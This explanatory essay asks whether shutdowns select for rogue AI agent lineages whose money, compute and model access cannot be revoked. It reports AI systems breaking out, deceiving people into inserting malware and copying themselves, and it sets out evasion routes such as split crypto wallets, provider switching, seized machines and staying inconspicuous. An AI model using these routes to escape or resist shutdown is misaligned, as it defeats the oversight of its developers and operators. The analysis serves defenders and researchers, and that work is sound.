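# Does shutting down rogue AI agents select for those whose resources cannot be revoked?

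## What a rogue AI lineage inherits and who can take it away

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it browse the web, write and run code, log in to services and send payments. Nearly all agents work for a person or a company that pays for them and can switch them off. Researchers also study whether agents could copy themselves out of their owners' reach and cover their own costs. Companies and governments could stop many such agents by taking away the resources they depend on. The worry is that agents whose money, computers and contacts nobody can take away would survive, and that their copies would replace the ones that were stopped.

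Suppose an agent has a rented cloud server, an API key for a commercial language model, a freelance platform profile with forty good reviews, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $3,000. It then makes a copy of itself.

The copy gets all of its parent's instructions and memory, which are text files, at almost no cost. It does not get the server, so the parent has to rent a second one, and if both are under one account the cloud company can close them together. The API key is a string of characters, so both agents can use it, but they share one bill, and both stop when the model provider cancels the key. Both can also log in to the freelance profile, but its forty reviews stay with that one account, and a suspension takes them from both. The wallet is the only resource the parent can choose to either share or split. Without any company's approval, it can share the secret key, so that both agents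 spend from the same $3,000, or open a new wallet for the copy and send some of the money there.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes agents that could fund their own operation, describes the same choice. If all copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer can hinder every copy at once by withdrawing the funds. Separate wallets remove that control. In a mixed version, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a shared one, as a kind of tax.

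Splitting the money also spreads the risk, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. The reader estimated that one unit of the cryptocurrency ether buys roughly 500 million tokens of model use (a token is a word or a piece of one) for a single child agent, or five million each for a hundred children, which is enough to get started. If someone then drains one child's wallet, the other ninety-nine carry on unless the same trick works on them too. If all hundred shared one API key, revoking it would stop them all at once.

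### Rogue AI, lineage and revocation

Here, "rogue AI" means an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any responsible operator, regardless of motive. This includes an agent whose owner lost interest and left it running, and one that somebody deliberately released with no way of recalling it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines a related term, "loss of control", more strictly, as a situation in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown until they form a self-sustaining population that runs without anyone's authorisation.

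A lineage is an agent together with the copies descended from it, and Qu and colleagues use the word in much the same sense. Once an agent can set up new instances, shutting down a single server ends the instance on it but leaves the lineage running.

Revocation is the withdrawal of a resource by a party with the power to cancel, freeze or ban it. In the legal literature on agents, the word often has a narrower meaning. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which the person or firm behind an agent can end its authority, and in which revoking one credential cancels every credential derived from it, including those of any sub-agents. *The Law of Stop* (2026) defines credentials as the passwords and digital keys that permit a program to use an account or service. The proposed system would work well against a family of agents whose permissions all come from one source, but it can't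 cancel a key that an agent generated for itself, because nobody issued that key.

A resource is revocable if a single identifiable party can withdraw it, and unrevocable if no single party can, though the difference is a matter of degree. Revocation also depends on someone noticing the agent. *Personality Self-Replicators* names this as the first difficulty, because an agent that does nothing conspicuous looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

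### Copying the weights or copying the files

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model. A weight replicator is an agent that copies its weights and runs them on hardware it has access to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication this way, as an agent deploying a complete working replica, including weights and supporting software, on other machines without human supervision. A persona replicator copies only its instructions and memory files and calls a model that someone else hosts.

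An agent's own files are much smaller than a model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, as its example. OpenClaw agents differ from one another only in a few text files totaling about 50 KB, and anyone can download the rest. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, twenty million times the size of those files. Even with the agent's history and to-do lists added, the essay estimates its size at around one megabyte, which a slow home connection can upload in about a second. Uploading the weights over the same connection would take nine days. Some AI companies have also begun to guard their weights against theft, while an OpenClaw agent's files sit on whatever machine its owner uses.

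The essay gives a harmless example of how little an agent has to do to copy itself. A woman tells her agent to make a copy of itself at a cloud company. While she sleeps, the agent rents a server with her credentials, installs the public software, copies its own files across and starts a second agent with the same personality.

A persona replicator is light because it relies on a model provider for every step of its reasoning. The provider bills for each request and can refuse the next one. A weight replicator doesn't need a model provider, but it needs far more expensive hardware, so it partly trades that dependence for a greater dependence on whoever owns the machines.

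The essay predicted in March 2026 that the first persona replicators would be vulnerable on this point. Only a few companies then sold models good enough for long tasks, and open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, lagged too far behind. But a persona can change models. In the *persona self replication experiment* of April 2026, a persona running on a specially tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o directed the copying of itself onto the ordinary GPT-4o and then onto Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. It also shaped weights to suit itself, which goes further than moving text files. The original had trouble telling the copy from itself. The essay predicts that the two kinds of replicator will merge as open models improve, because an agent made of text files will be able to run an open model of its own.

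### Keys, coins and computers

Much of the argument turns on a few pieces of technology that a newcomer may not know.

An API key is a password that identifies a customer's software to an online service. The software sends the key with each request, and the service checks it and charges the customer's account. The service can cancel the key at any time, and requests that use it then fail.

A private key is also a long secret, but no company issues it. Cryptocurrencies record who owns what on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Those computers accept a payment if it carries a signature that only the right private key can produce. Self-custody means holding that key oneself, without a bank or exchange. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever or whatever has the key controls the wallet, and that the network's own rules include no way to disable a wallet.

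A bank that cannot freeze an agent's money cannot reverse a theft of it either, and agents can be careless about guarding what they hold. *The Law of Stop* recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to hold a fixed price, usually one US dollar. In the most common design, a company keeps reserves and promises to redeem each token for a dollar. The stable price suits an agent with bills in dollars. But the company can often freeze the tokens at a particular address, so a private key protects them less well than it protects ether.

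A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. The network's computers run it as written whenever someone sends it a transaction. It can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met, without a company handling the payment. Some developers, however, keep the power to pause or change their contracts.

Decentralized compute is computing power that many independent providers rent out through a shared protocol, generally for cryptocurrency. A customer turned away by one provider can try another. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes networks that already sell access to language models this way. It pairs these networks with trusted execution environments, which are sealed regions of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what happens inside. An agent running in one can generate its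 own keys, and nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract them or sign in its place, though the machine's owner can still turn the machine off.

Know-your-customer rules require providers to verify a customer's identity before serving them. Banks ask for identity documents, and an AI agent has none of its own. Qu and colleagues give this as a main reason why self-funding agents would depend on sellers who take cryptocurrency.

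### Who can withdraw what

The table compares the two forms of each resource. Some entries in the last column fit the label better than others.

| Resource | Revocable form | Who can withdraw it | Form that writers call unrevocable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Bank account, payment card, balance at a crypto exchange, most stablecoins | The bank, card company, exchange or stablecoin issuer | Cryptocurrency such as ether in self-custody |
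| Hosting | Server at a commercial cloud company | The cloud company | Decentralized compute, sometimes with a trusted execution environment |
| Model access | API key for a commercial model | The model provider | Published or stolen weights that the lineage runs itself |
| Identity and reputation | Freelance profile, email or social media account | The platform | Identity and reputation record on a blockchain |
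| Customers | Clients who arrive through a marketplace | The marketplace | People or other agents who pay directly, wallet to wallet or through a smart contract |

A lineage needs something from nearly every row at once. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that has crossed the break-even line, so that its expected revenue R covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

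The costs in the formula are, in order, model use, outside tools, computing and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. Each cost is a payment to somebody who might decline it, so the formula also lists what the agent depends on. A rich agent may still stop the moment its host closes the server, and a wallet that nobody can seize does little for an agent that can't find anyone to sell it computing power.

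In the row for model access, the hard part is getting the weights back once others have them. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that if the public has a model's weights and the model is small enough to run on an unmonitored computing cluster, preventing its use could become effectively impossible. Even if only a limited group had the weights, verifying that nobody had copied them further would be extremely difficult. Running the weights still requires a machine, so the row above also applies.

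*Agent Inheritance Protocol* points to ERC-8004, a technical standard that gives agents an identity and a reputation on a blockchain, which they can carry from one service to another. Platforms can't delete that record, but customers don't have to trust it, and bad reviews would be as permanent as good ones.

Seized machines, meaning computers or services that an agent uses without their owners' consent, fit neither side of the table. Each is revocable in one sense, because its owner can clean or unplug it and whoever runs its network can disconnect it. But the owner may not know that anything is wrong, and there is no account to cancel and no supplier who could cut off all the machines together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, reports that an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself across four test machines on three continents.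 The paper argues that there is "no single off switch" once an agent spreads like this outside a laboratory. Defenders would have to recover the machines one owner at a time or find a weakness that the copies share.

### What has happened so far

No self-sustaining rogue AI lineage was publicly known in the autumn of 2026. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorted the year's alarming headlines into four types. Two had already happened: breaking in, where an AI gains unauthorised access to someone's systems, and breaking out, where it leaves the environment meant to contain it. In October, Sourbut described the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

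The standard example of a breakout is the attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in the spring and summer of 2026. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported further incidents in August. In one, during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into inserting malware into an open-source software project. On 30 November, *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) reviewed the year's "escaped AI" stories and found the Hugging Face attack, a misconfigured test, a flaw in how a coding tool trusted its host computer, and a controlled study. None of these involved an AI running on its own resources.

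Researchers study insider infiltration separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of "rogue deployment" by agents working inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Such an agent would run on the company's machines and have little need for a wallet.

Estimates of what lineages on outside infrastructure can do have changed quickly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a June survey that coined the term "unstoppable autonomous agents", judged that AI models could not yet copy themselves onto such infrastructure, but it relied on tests older than Palisade's from May.

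So the argument about selection concerns a population that does not yet exist, although [agents with their own wallets](#) already do.

Shutdowns would select for agents with hard-to-revoke resources only if revocation affected lineages with revocable resources more, copies inherited this difference in revocability, and the harder-to-revoke resources didn't cost so much that lineages relying on them barely grew. Developers might also add to the pressure. Qu and colleagues note that many of the risks to deployed agents come from account suspensions, limits on API use and changes of platform policy, which gives developers who want steady income a commercial reason to build agents that don't depend on any single platform.

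Even if shutdowns do select for rogue agents whose resources cannot be revoked, a cloud company that finds one on its servers is unlikely to leave it running for fear of what might replace it. It could still matter whether the company acts alone or with the model provider and the exchange, and whether they leave any copies of the agent behind.

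## The selection argument and the arithmetic behind it

The worry that shutdowns favor lineages with hard-to-revoke resources is an argument from natural selection. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rogue lineages differ in the resources they rely on. Some depend on revocable resources (type R), and others on unrevocable ones (type U).
2. Copies inherit their parent's type.
3. Revocation removes type R agents faster than type U agents.
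4. Type U therefore makes up a growing share of the agents still running.

The premises match the conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants multiply at different rates. These conditions don't require genes, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies them to AI systems. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) adds that variation must be limited. If every copy differed from its parent at random, a lineage with a good arrangement would lose it in the next generation.

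The conclusion also depends on how much growth type U gives up for its protection.

### Where the argument comes from

Most writers have made only part of the selection argument. An early version is a parable on LessWrong about a coding agent, Agent A, whose creator gives it $50 and leaves it to run on its own. Agent A takes programming jobs on a freelance platform and keeps its earnings in a crypto wallet. Once it has more than $150, it starts a copy with $50 and a note of the lessons it has learned. One descendant bids low and multiplies. Another takes on jobs that are too hard, runs out of money and stops. The story covers variation and inheritance, but which agents survive depends almost entirely on profit. The platforms intervene against a line of scammers only after it has copied itself dozens of times. Some descendants leave the freelance platform to sell their own software, but only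 because too many agents are bidding for too few jobs.

In the comments under *Personality Self-Replicators*, a reader argued that model providers cannot stop an agent that can switch providers or fall back on an open model, and that an evolving, diverse population of such agents would be very hard to shut down. The author agreed in part. Agents running their own weights would usually do better than agents renting a model, because they are much harder to shut down, though the lightweight persona replicators would keep some niches that are too expensive for weight replicators. But the author was less sure that such a population would get started, because many lineages go extinct and much depends on how well agents can hide from model providers and how the average altered copy compares with its parent.

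*Evolvable AI*, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), considers the broader danger of AI systems evolving in the open with nobody controlling their reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry quotes their claim that attempts at control, "unless 100% efficient", will select for the ability to get around them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry is skeptical of much else in *Evolvable AI* but accepts this point for any AI that reproduces in the wild. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) adds the example of chemotherapy, which can shrink a tumor but leave behind the drug-tolerant cells that cause a relapse.

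*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) states the third premise in an extreme form: if an agent is itself decentralized, there is "no way in principle" to take it down. Type U's revocation rate would then be zero, but type U would still not automatically win.

### When type U gains share

Resistant bacteria often grow more slowly than susceptible ones when no drug is present. Type U would probably also grow more slowly when no one is shutting agents down, because keeping its resources unrevocable limits its options. Many customers pay only by card or through a marketplace, and fewer companies sell servers for cryptocurrency. A lineage that runs an open model also needs expensive hardware and may get a weaker model than it could have rented.

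Let g be the rate at which a type would multiply if nobody revoked anything, and r its revocation rate. Type R then grows at g_R − r_R and type U at g_U − r_U. Take the number of U agents divided by the number of R agents. The natural logarithm of that ratio changes at the difference between the two growth rates, which comes to

s = (r_R − r_U) − (g_R − g_U)

The first bracket is the extra revocation that type R faces, and the second is the disadvantage of having resources that cannot be revoked. Type U gains share only if s is positive.

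An example with invented numbers, all per week, shows how this works. Before revocation, type R grows at 0.30 and type U at 0.12, so R doubles in a little over two weeks and U in nearly six. The cost of unrevocability is 0.18. Type U's revocation rate is 0.02. Then s is zero when type R's revocation rate is 0.20, and that is the threshold. (These rates compound continuously, so a revocation rate of 0.20 means losing about 18% of copies in a week.)

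If type R's revocation rate is 0.10, its agents face five times type U's risk of revocation, yet type R gains share because it still grows faster after its losses. A lineage that had moved everything into self-custody and decentralized compute would be safer but would fall further behind each week.

At a revocation rate of 0.25, s is 0.05 and type U gains. Type U takes ln((1 − p)/p)/s weeks to grow from a starting share p to half the population. Starting from 1%, that is 4.6/0.05, or about 92 weeks. At a revocation rate of 0.50, s is 0.30 and the same growth takes about 15 weeks.

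The starting share matters a lot when s is small. If type U began at 0.1% rather than 1%, it would need another 46 weeks at the slower pace, and if no lineage started with type U resources, selection could not increase its share. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a general result of this kind for a model in which lineages with different fixed behaviors compete after their environment changes. A population that adapts by selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best-suited individuals are rare at first.

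No rogue lineages are publicly known, so nobody has measured either bracket for them. The example shows only that a large difference in revocation rates does not settle the question.

### Shares and numbers

A rising share of type U does not mean a rising number of agents. Take the same invented rates and start with 990 type R agents and 10 of type U. After 26 weeks the population looks like this:

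| Type R's revocation rate | s | Type R agents | Type U agents | Type U's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 179,000 | 135 | 0.07% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 3,630 | 135 | 3.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 5 | 135 | 96% |

The number of type U agents is the same in every row because harder revocation removed only the other agents. Defenders would surely rather face 140 agents than 179,000, even if nearly all of the 140 have money that nobody can freeze.

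In the bottom row, though, the total population recovers after falling to about 87 agents in week 18. By week 46 it is back at 1,000, nearly all of them type U, so a defender who judged the campaign by the week 18 total would wrongly think it had worked. To make type U shrink as well, defenders would have to raise its revocation rate above 0.12, which more bans on type R would not do.

New arrivals can also keep type R ahead for longer. Cadotte shows that the number of unauthorized copies can keep growing even if each one leaves fewer than one successor on average, as long as an expanding authorized population keeps producing more of them. Abandoned or escaped agents could replenish type R this way, since most agents today start with ordinary accounts. Under the bottom row's assumptions, if 50 new type R agents appeared every week, type R would level off at about 250 agents, and type U would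 need about 32 weeks to catch up instead of 15.

The arithmetic so far assumes that the two types do not affect each other. If they compete for the same customers or machines, the number of type U agents depends on what happens to type R. A resistant type grows faster once its susceptible competitors are gone, an effect ecologists call competitive release.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that crowding slows both types by the same amount, because each new agent takes work from all the others. With a revocation rate of 0.10, type R would grow at 0.20 a week in an empty market, and it multiplies until crowding cancels that growth. Type U would grow at only 0.10 in an empty market, so in a market that type R has filled, it shrinks at 0.10 and would eventually die out. If type R's revocation rate then rises to 0.50, type R collapses, the crowding ends, and type U starts growing at 0.10. In this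 case, the bans produce more type U agents than there would otherwise have been. The formula for s is unchanged, because crowding slows both types equally and cancels out.

The strength of this effect would depend on how much the two types' niches overlap. Another reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* expected cheap replicators to fill any niche that could support a few of them almost immediately, so niches would normally be crowded. But type R agents might mostly serve clients on freelance platforms, while type U agents sell to other agents for cryptocurrency. Banning type R agents from those platforms would then leave work that type U agents could not take over. Two agents that have broken into the same computer compete more clearly, because they share its processor and one may attract an investigation that removes both.

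The types might even need each other. In one of Cadotte's mathematical examples, two lineages each decline alone but grow exponentially together, because each raises the other's rate of reproduction. Similarly, a type U lineage with plenty of ether but no customers could hire type R agents that have good reviews on a marketplace. Revoking the marketplace accounts would then hurt both. Whether a ban helps or hurts type U therefore depends on who trades with whom, and can't be predicted from the growth rates of the separate types.

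### What a copy actually inherits

The second premise is complicated because copies inherit money and habits differently. A parent that keeps $3,000 in ether can give its copy half of it. If every parent did this and no agent earned anything, an agent ten generations down would have less than $3. The instruction to keep savings in a wallet, however, is copied in full. A lineage can therefore be type U by habit while most of its members have too little money to buy computing power.

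Selection can act on AI agents that differ only in their written instructions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) placed 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated market for arithmetic answers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. One version of the market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and another charged them one unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

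After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market with fines. In the market that charged by the token, it had fallen from 37% to 10%, and the agents were writing about half as much. The agents were not told the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned these changes. Payments in the second market did not depend on accuracy. Accuracy fell there because selection favored short answers, and models make more mistakes when they write out less of their working. In the same way, bans that favor wallet-holding lineages could spread other traits that happen to go with wallets.

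Inheritance was simpler in the experiment than it would be among rogue agents. Each new agent had one parent, and nothing passed between agents in the same generation. A rogue agent could read another agent's instructions on a public forum and adopt them. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that agents made of text files can split and combine freely, with no sharp boundaries between species. If self-custody spread this way, the share of agents using it would rise even if no lineage outgrew another.

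Selection also requires that an agent's survival depend on the type of resources it uses. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use Peter Godfrey-Smith's list of features that make a process more or less Darwinian. One is how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics rather than luck. An agent may outlast its relatives by luck, because its server belongs to a company that answers complaints slowly. Its descendants will not inherit that advantage unless they rent from the same company.

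Many real agents would be mixtures. One might keep its savings in ether, rent an ordinary cloud server and call a commercial model. It needs all three to run, so its revocation rate is at least that of the server and the API key. It would count as type U in a survey of wallets but as type R to the cloud company. A better model would place each lineage on a scale of revocability. Selection could then shift the average gradually, but only if small changes in revocability affected survival. An agent that replaced one of three revocable resources might pay more and be almost no more likely to survive.

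The biggest problem for the second premise is that a lineage can change type within one lifetime. Unlike a bacterium, which cannot decide to become resistant, an agent can switch type in an afternoon by moving its savings. If a fraction m of the type R agents switch to type U each week, the ratio x of U to R changes at a rate of (s + m)x + m per week.

With s at 0.05, if only 1% of type R agents switch to type U each week, type U grows from 1% to half the population in about 31 weeks instead of 92. The starting share then hardly matters, because growth to half would take about 32 weeks even with no type U agents in the first week. Lo and Zhao find the same pattern in their own model. Once individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, adaptation no longer depends on the spread of a rare type.

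Switching can keep type U in the population even when selection is against it. If s is −0.10, as it was when companies revoked type R at a rate of 0.10, selection alone would eliminate type U. But if 1% of type R agents switch to type U each week, type U settles at 10% of the population. So finding lineages with hard-to-revoke resources would not, by itself, show that revocation had selected for them.

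### Choosing the resource in advance

The best-known case for natural selection among AI systems concerns agents that have owners, not rogue ones. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures and leave selection as a dominant force in AI development. He also argues that selection tends to produce selfish agents, which gain influence at human expense. Agents with fewer scruples have more options, so customers who want results will adopt them and companies will copy their designs. Hendrycks also expects that some agents will make themselves part of power grids and financial systems, where switching them off would do too much damage, so an agent could be hard to revoke even without cryptocurrency.

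Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that this tells us little. Dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs because breeders chose which ones reproduced. In their view, Hendrycks starts from the minimal definition of selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. As long as developers, customers and regulators pick which systems get copied, and prefer obliging ones, competition need not favor selfishness. They point out that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish crashes.

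This reply works reasonably well against Hendrycks's claim about markets, but it does not cover rogue lineages, which by definition have no breeder. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect most of the dangers Hendrycks describes if AI systems "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision.

Another part of their paper fits the selection argument less well. They write that even feral AI systems might not evolve blindly, because intelligent agents could plan their own evolution. An agent that knows cloud companies close accounts can decide to spread its risks without generations of bans selecting for that behavior. A person who builds an agent and wants it to keep running knows this too, and Qu and colleagues had already pointed out the commercial reasons for avoiding dependence on one platform. If rogue lineages started out with hard-to-revoke resources because someone planned it,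 revocation would have had little left to select for.

The Hugging Face attack is one of the few real cases that offer evidence on how likely agents are to plan ahead like this. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, the OpenAI agents involved did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computers, and their weights stayed on hardware that OpenAI controlled. The essay calls them rogue but not sovereign, because an agent trying to survive a shutdown would have taken such steps.

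There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that every capable planner will protect itself. The usual argument is that a planner cannot reach its goals once someone has switched it off. *Instrumental succession* objects that this assumes the system already has either a disposition to self-preservation or a fixed final goal, and attributes most reported cases of self-preserving AI to imitation of human behavior in the training data. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly argues that current systems have nothing like the drives of evolved creatures. But an agent that only imitates self-preservation would still move money into a wallet. And a human designer who wants an agent to last can write that into its instructions, whatever the model would have done otherwise. Human planning is therefore the stronger half of the objection, at least for the first generation of such agents.

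Müller and colleagues think foresight is a reason to worry more. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes that AI systems could inherit what their parents had learned and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Lo and Zhao's results support them on speed. When learning works well enough, the fastest to adapt are agents that learn and also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. Agents that only learn come next, and selection alone is slowest.

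But speed helps only if the agents have identified the right threat. Lo and Zhao also study agents that test their variants against a mistaken target, and find that searching harder leads them to the wrong behavior sooner. A rogue agent might work hard to protect its money when its cloud company is about to close its account. Its descendants would become very good at hiding funds but keep losing their servers. Selection acts on what actually happens to the agents, so it could eventually correct the mistake, perhaps slowly.

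If the objection holds, the population would still mostly move toward type U, but selection may not be the cause. The cause matters to defenders. If designers choose wallets and decentralized compute before anyone has banned an agent, a cloud company gains nothing by sparing type R agents, since type U would have appeared anyway. If agents or their designers switch after watching others lose their accounts, bans push the population toward type U faster than selection would. In that case, a secret ban would do less of this kind of harm than a publicized one, whereas selection among lineages with fixed habits would continue even if every ban were secret.

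The two camps also disagree about how close this is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to laboratory tests, including Palisade's, in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They say this makes uncontrolled evolution possible, though they do not call it evolution yet. Boudry replies that today's systems are still fully domesticated, and expects that even feral ones would face a long arms race with defenders, as computer viruses have. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

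### Telling selection from choice

If such a population appeared, a rising share of type U would be weak evidence of selection on its own. Cadotte writes that evidence of Darwinian evolution in deployed agents would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Cadotte uses the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's share into selection, where some parents contribute more to the next generation, and transmission, where descendants differ from their parents.

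In another invented example, a population has 900 type R agents and 100 type U agents. In one month, companies shut down 450 type R agents and 10 type U agents, leaving 450 and 90, so type U's share rises from 10% to 16.7%. Then 60 of the surviving type R agents switch to type U resources, which raises the share to 27.8%. Selection accounts for less than 7 points of the rise and switching for about 11. Anyone who counted agents only at the start and end of the month would see the share rise from 10% to 27.8% after a wave of bans and would probably attribute the whole rise to selection.

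The dates of the changes would help distinguish selection from other explanations. If most lineages already had type U resources before the first bans, their designers or the agents themselves must have chosen them for another reason. If individual agents moved their funds in the days after another agent was banned, they were responding to the news. Under selection, lineages should keep the arrangement they started with while the number of lineages of each type changes.

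Ancestry would also help distinguish selection from choice or imitation. If nearly all the wallet-holders came from a few founders, that would look more like selection, while hundreds of unrelated lineages all adopting self-custody would look like choice or imitation. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token-priced market, an average of only 1.3 of the 20 founding lineages survived to the last round, and in eight of the ten runs every remaining agent descended from a single founder. When the researchers instead removed agents at random, an average of 6.7 founding lineages survived. However, ancestry can fail to reveal selection. The market that fined wrong answers kept 5.1 founding lineages, close to the 6.7 under random removal, although accuracy there had risen to 94%.

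The neutral version also tested whether the copying process was biased. Even without selection, average accuracy rose from 38% to 67% as Claude rewrote the prompts. With only ten runs, the change was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that the rewriting itself was biased. Rogue agents that edit their copies' instructions could likewise drift toward crypto wallets only because the underlying model tends to suggest them.

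Seeing what happens when revocation eases would also help. In the worked example, if nobody revoked type R at all, s would be −0.20, and the ratio of U to R would halve about every three and a half weeks. Lineages that selection had favored only because of the bans would lose ground to cheaper competitors. Researchers would not let rogue agents run free to test this, but they could compare the agents they find under different countries and companies, since some will enforce their rules less strictly than others.

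Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a deployment has become able to evolve. For resources, that would mean recording each agent's parent, what it relied on when it started and when it stopped, and what stopped it, such as a ban or an empty wallet. These records would be scattered across different sources. A model provider sees requests, a cloud company sees servers, and a public blockchain shows payments between addresses without identifying which addresses belong to agents. Bank and card records are private, so outside researchers may find type U agents easier to count than type R agents, and a survey based on blockchain data could report a shift toward type U that never happened.

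## How far the "unrevocable" resources can in fact be revoked

Whether type U lineages could outlast a wave of bans depends on how hard it is to take away their money, computers and models. In 2026 Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the venture capital firm Dragonfly, claimed that self-custodied money and decentralized compute already supply everything a rogue AI needs. The cryptocurrency companies that Dragonfly backs would gain if AI agents became their customers. But his claim is about engineering, and anyone can check it by finding out who holds which powers over each system.

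*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, by Bill Marino and Ari Juels, bases its technical case on four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means no bank or government controls the owner's access to the money, so nobody can freeze a wallet or halt a payment. Immutability means nobody can undo a payment or rewrite a contract once the network has accepted it. Pseudonymity means the ledger shows addresses instead of names. The fourth property is that smart contracts can pay automatically, so someone selling computing power need not know or trust the buyer. Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, the term for a potentially very harmful ability that developers test their models for.

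Marino and Juels also concede that the first three properties have gaps. Exchanges check their customers, and some wallets are custodial, meaning a company holds the keys. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, Ethereum has undone transactions at least once, and some contracts include an escape hatch. They accept that such gaps would make the harms milder. All four properties concern money and contracts, but an agent also needs a computer to run on.

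### Coins, stablecoins and exchanges

A blockchain's native coin, such as ether on Ethereum, is part of the network's own rules, and the network moves it for anyone with the right key. A stablecoin such as USDT or USDC is an entry in a smart contract that a company controls. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze tokens. The issuer adds an address to a blacklist inside the contract, and every later attempt to move tokens from that address fails. Tether can also destroy a frozen balance and issue the same amount to someone else.

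Tether and Circle both use this power. Wu and colleagues count more than $1.5 billion frozen on Ethereum between November 2017 and August 2025. *StableAML* (2026) cites more than $4 billion in USDT and $1 billion in USDC, which may include tokens on other blockchains. Individual freezes listed in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) include $182 million frozen by Tether and linked to Venezuela's state oil company, and about $75,000 frozen by Circle and linked to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from. But freezes can come too late. At least 7.3% of the sanctioned USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses that Wu and colleagues studied were already empty.

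An agent could hold only native coins, but agents that pay for things mostly use stablecoins. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3) that Juels co-edited, payments over x402 (a protocol that lets software pay for web services) and similar systems are overwhelmingly in stablecoins because agents need a predictable unit of account. Marino and Juels note that money launderers also use stablecoins heavily despite the freezes.

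A hypothetical agent with $3,000 and weekly bills of $300 could pay them for ten weeks, but only for six if it held the money in ether and the price fell by 40%. An agent that holds ether so that no issuer can freeze its money accepts this risk, which stablecoins are designed to avoid. Some stablecoins have no company behind them and are backed by other crypto tokens, but those may include tokens that an issuer can freeze.

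Native coins are also easier to freeze on some networks than on others. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could have added the ability with fairly small changes. Two networks have intervened against thieves who held the keys to their wallets. In October 2022 the validators of BNB Chain, who run the computers that approve its transactions, halted the network after a $570 million theft. In May 2025 the Sui network froze $162 million stolen from Cetus, a crypto exchange, and a vote with 90.9% support then approved its recovery.

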